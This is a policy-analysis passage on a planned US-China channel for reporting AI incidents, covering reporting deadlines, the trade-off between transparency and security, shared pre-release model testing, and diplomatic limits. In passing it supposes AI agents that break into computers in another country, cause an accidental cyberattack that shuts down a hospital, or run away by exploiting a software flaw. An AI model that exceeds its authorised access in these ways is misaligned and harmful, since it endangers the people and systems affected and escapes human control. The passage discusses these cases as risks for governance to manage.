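The channel might prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But neither government would learn from the channel how far the other's labs had got, because a lab could carry out a recursion without having an accident to report.

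Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. California's 15-day deadline for most such reports is far too slow for a hotline, and China's internet regulator apparently learned from Anthropic about two Chinese labs' suspected data leaks. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Transparency again conflicts with security here, because a useful warning about a runaway agent might have to identify the software flaw the agent had exploited, which the other government's hackers could then use.

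The talks could do more to help each country see the other's AI progress if they produced common tests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese labs used the same tests and shared the results, each government could judge the other's models earlier and more accurately. The labs would give up little, since test scores reveal much less than weights or research methods. But each government would still have to trust the other's labs to test their best models and report the scores honestly.

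Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of that summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

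A call between the two governments would also help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
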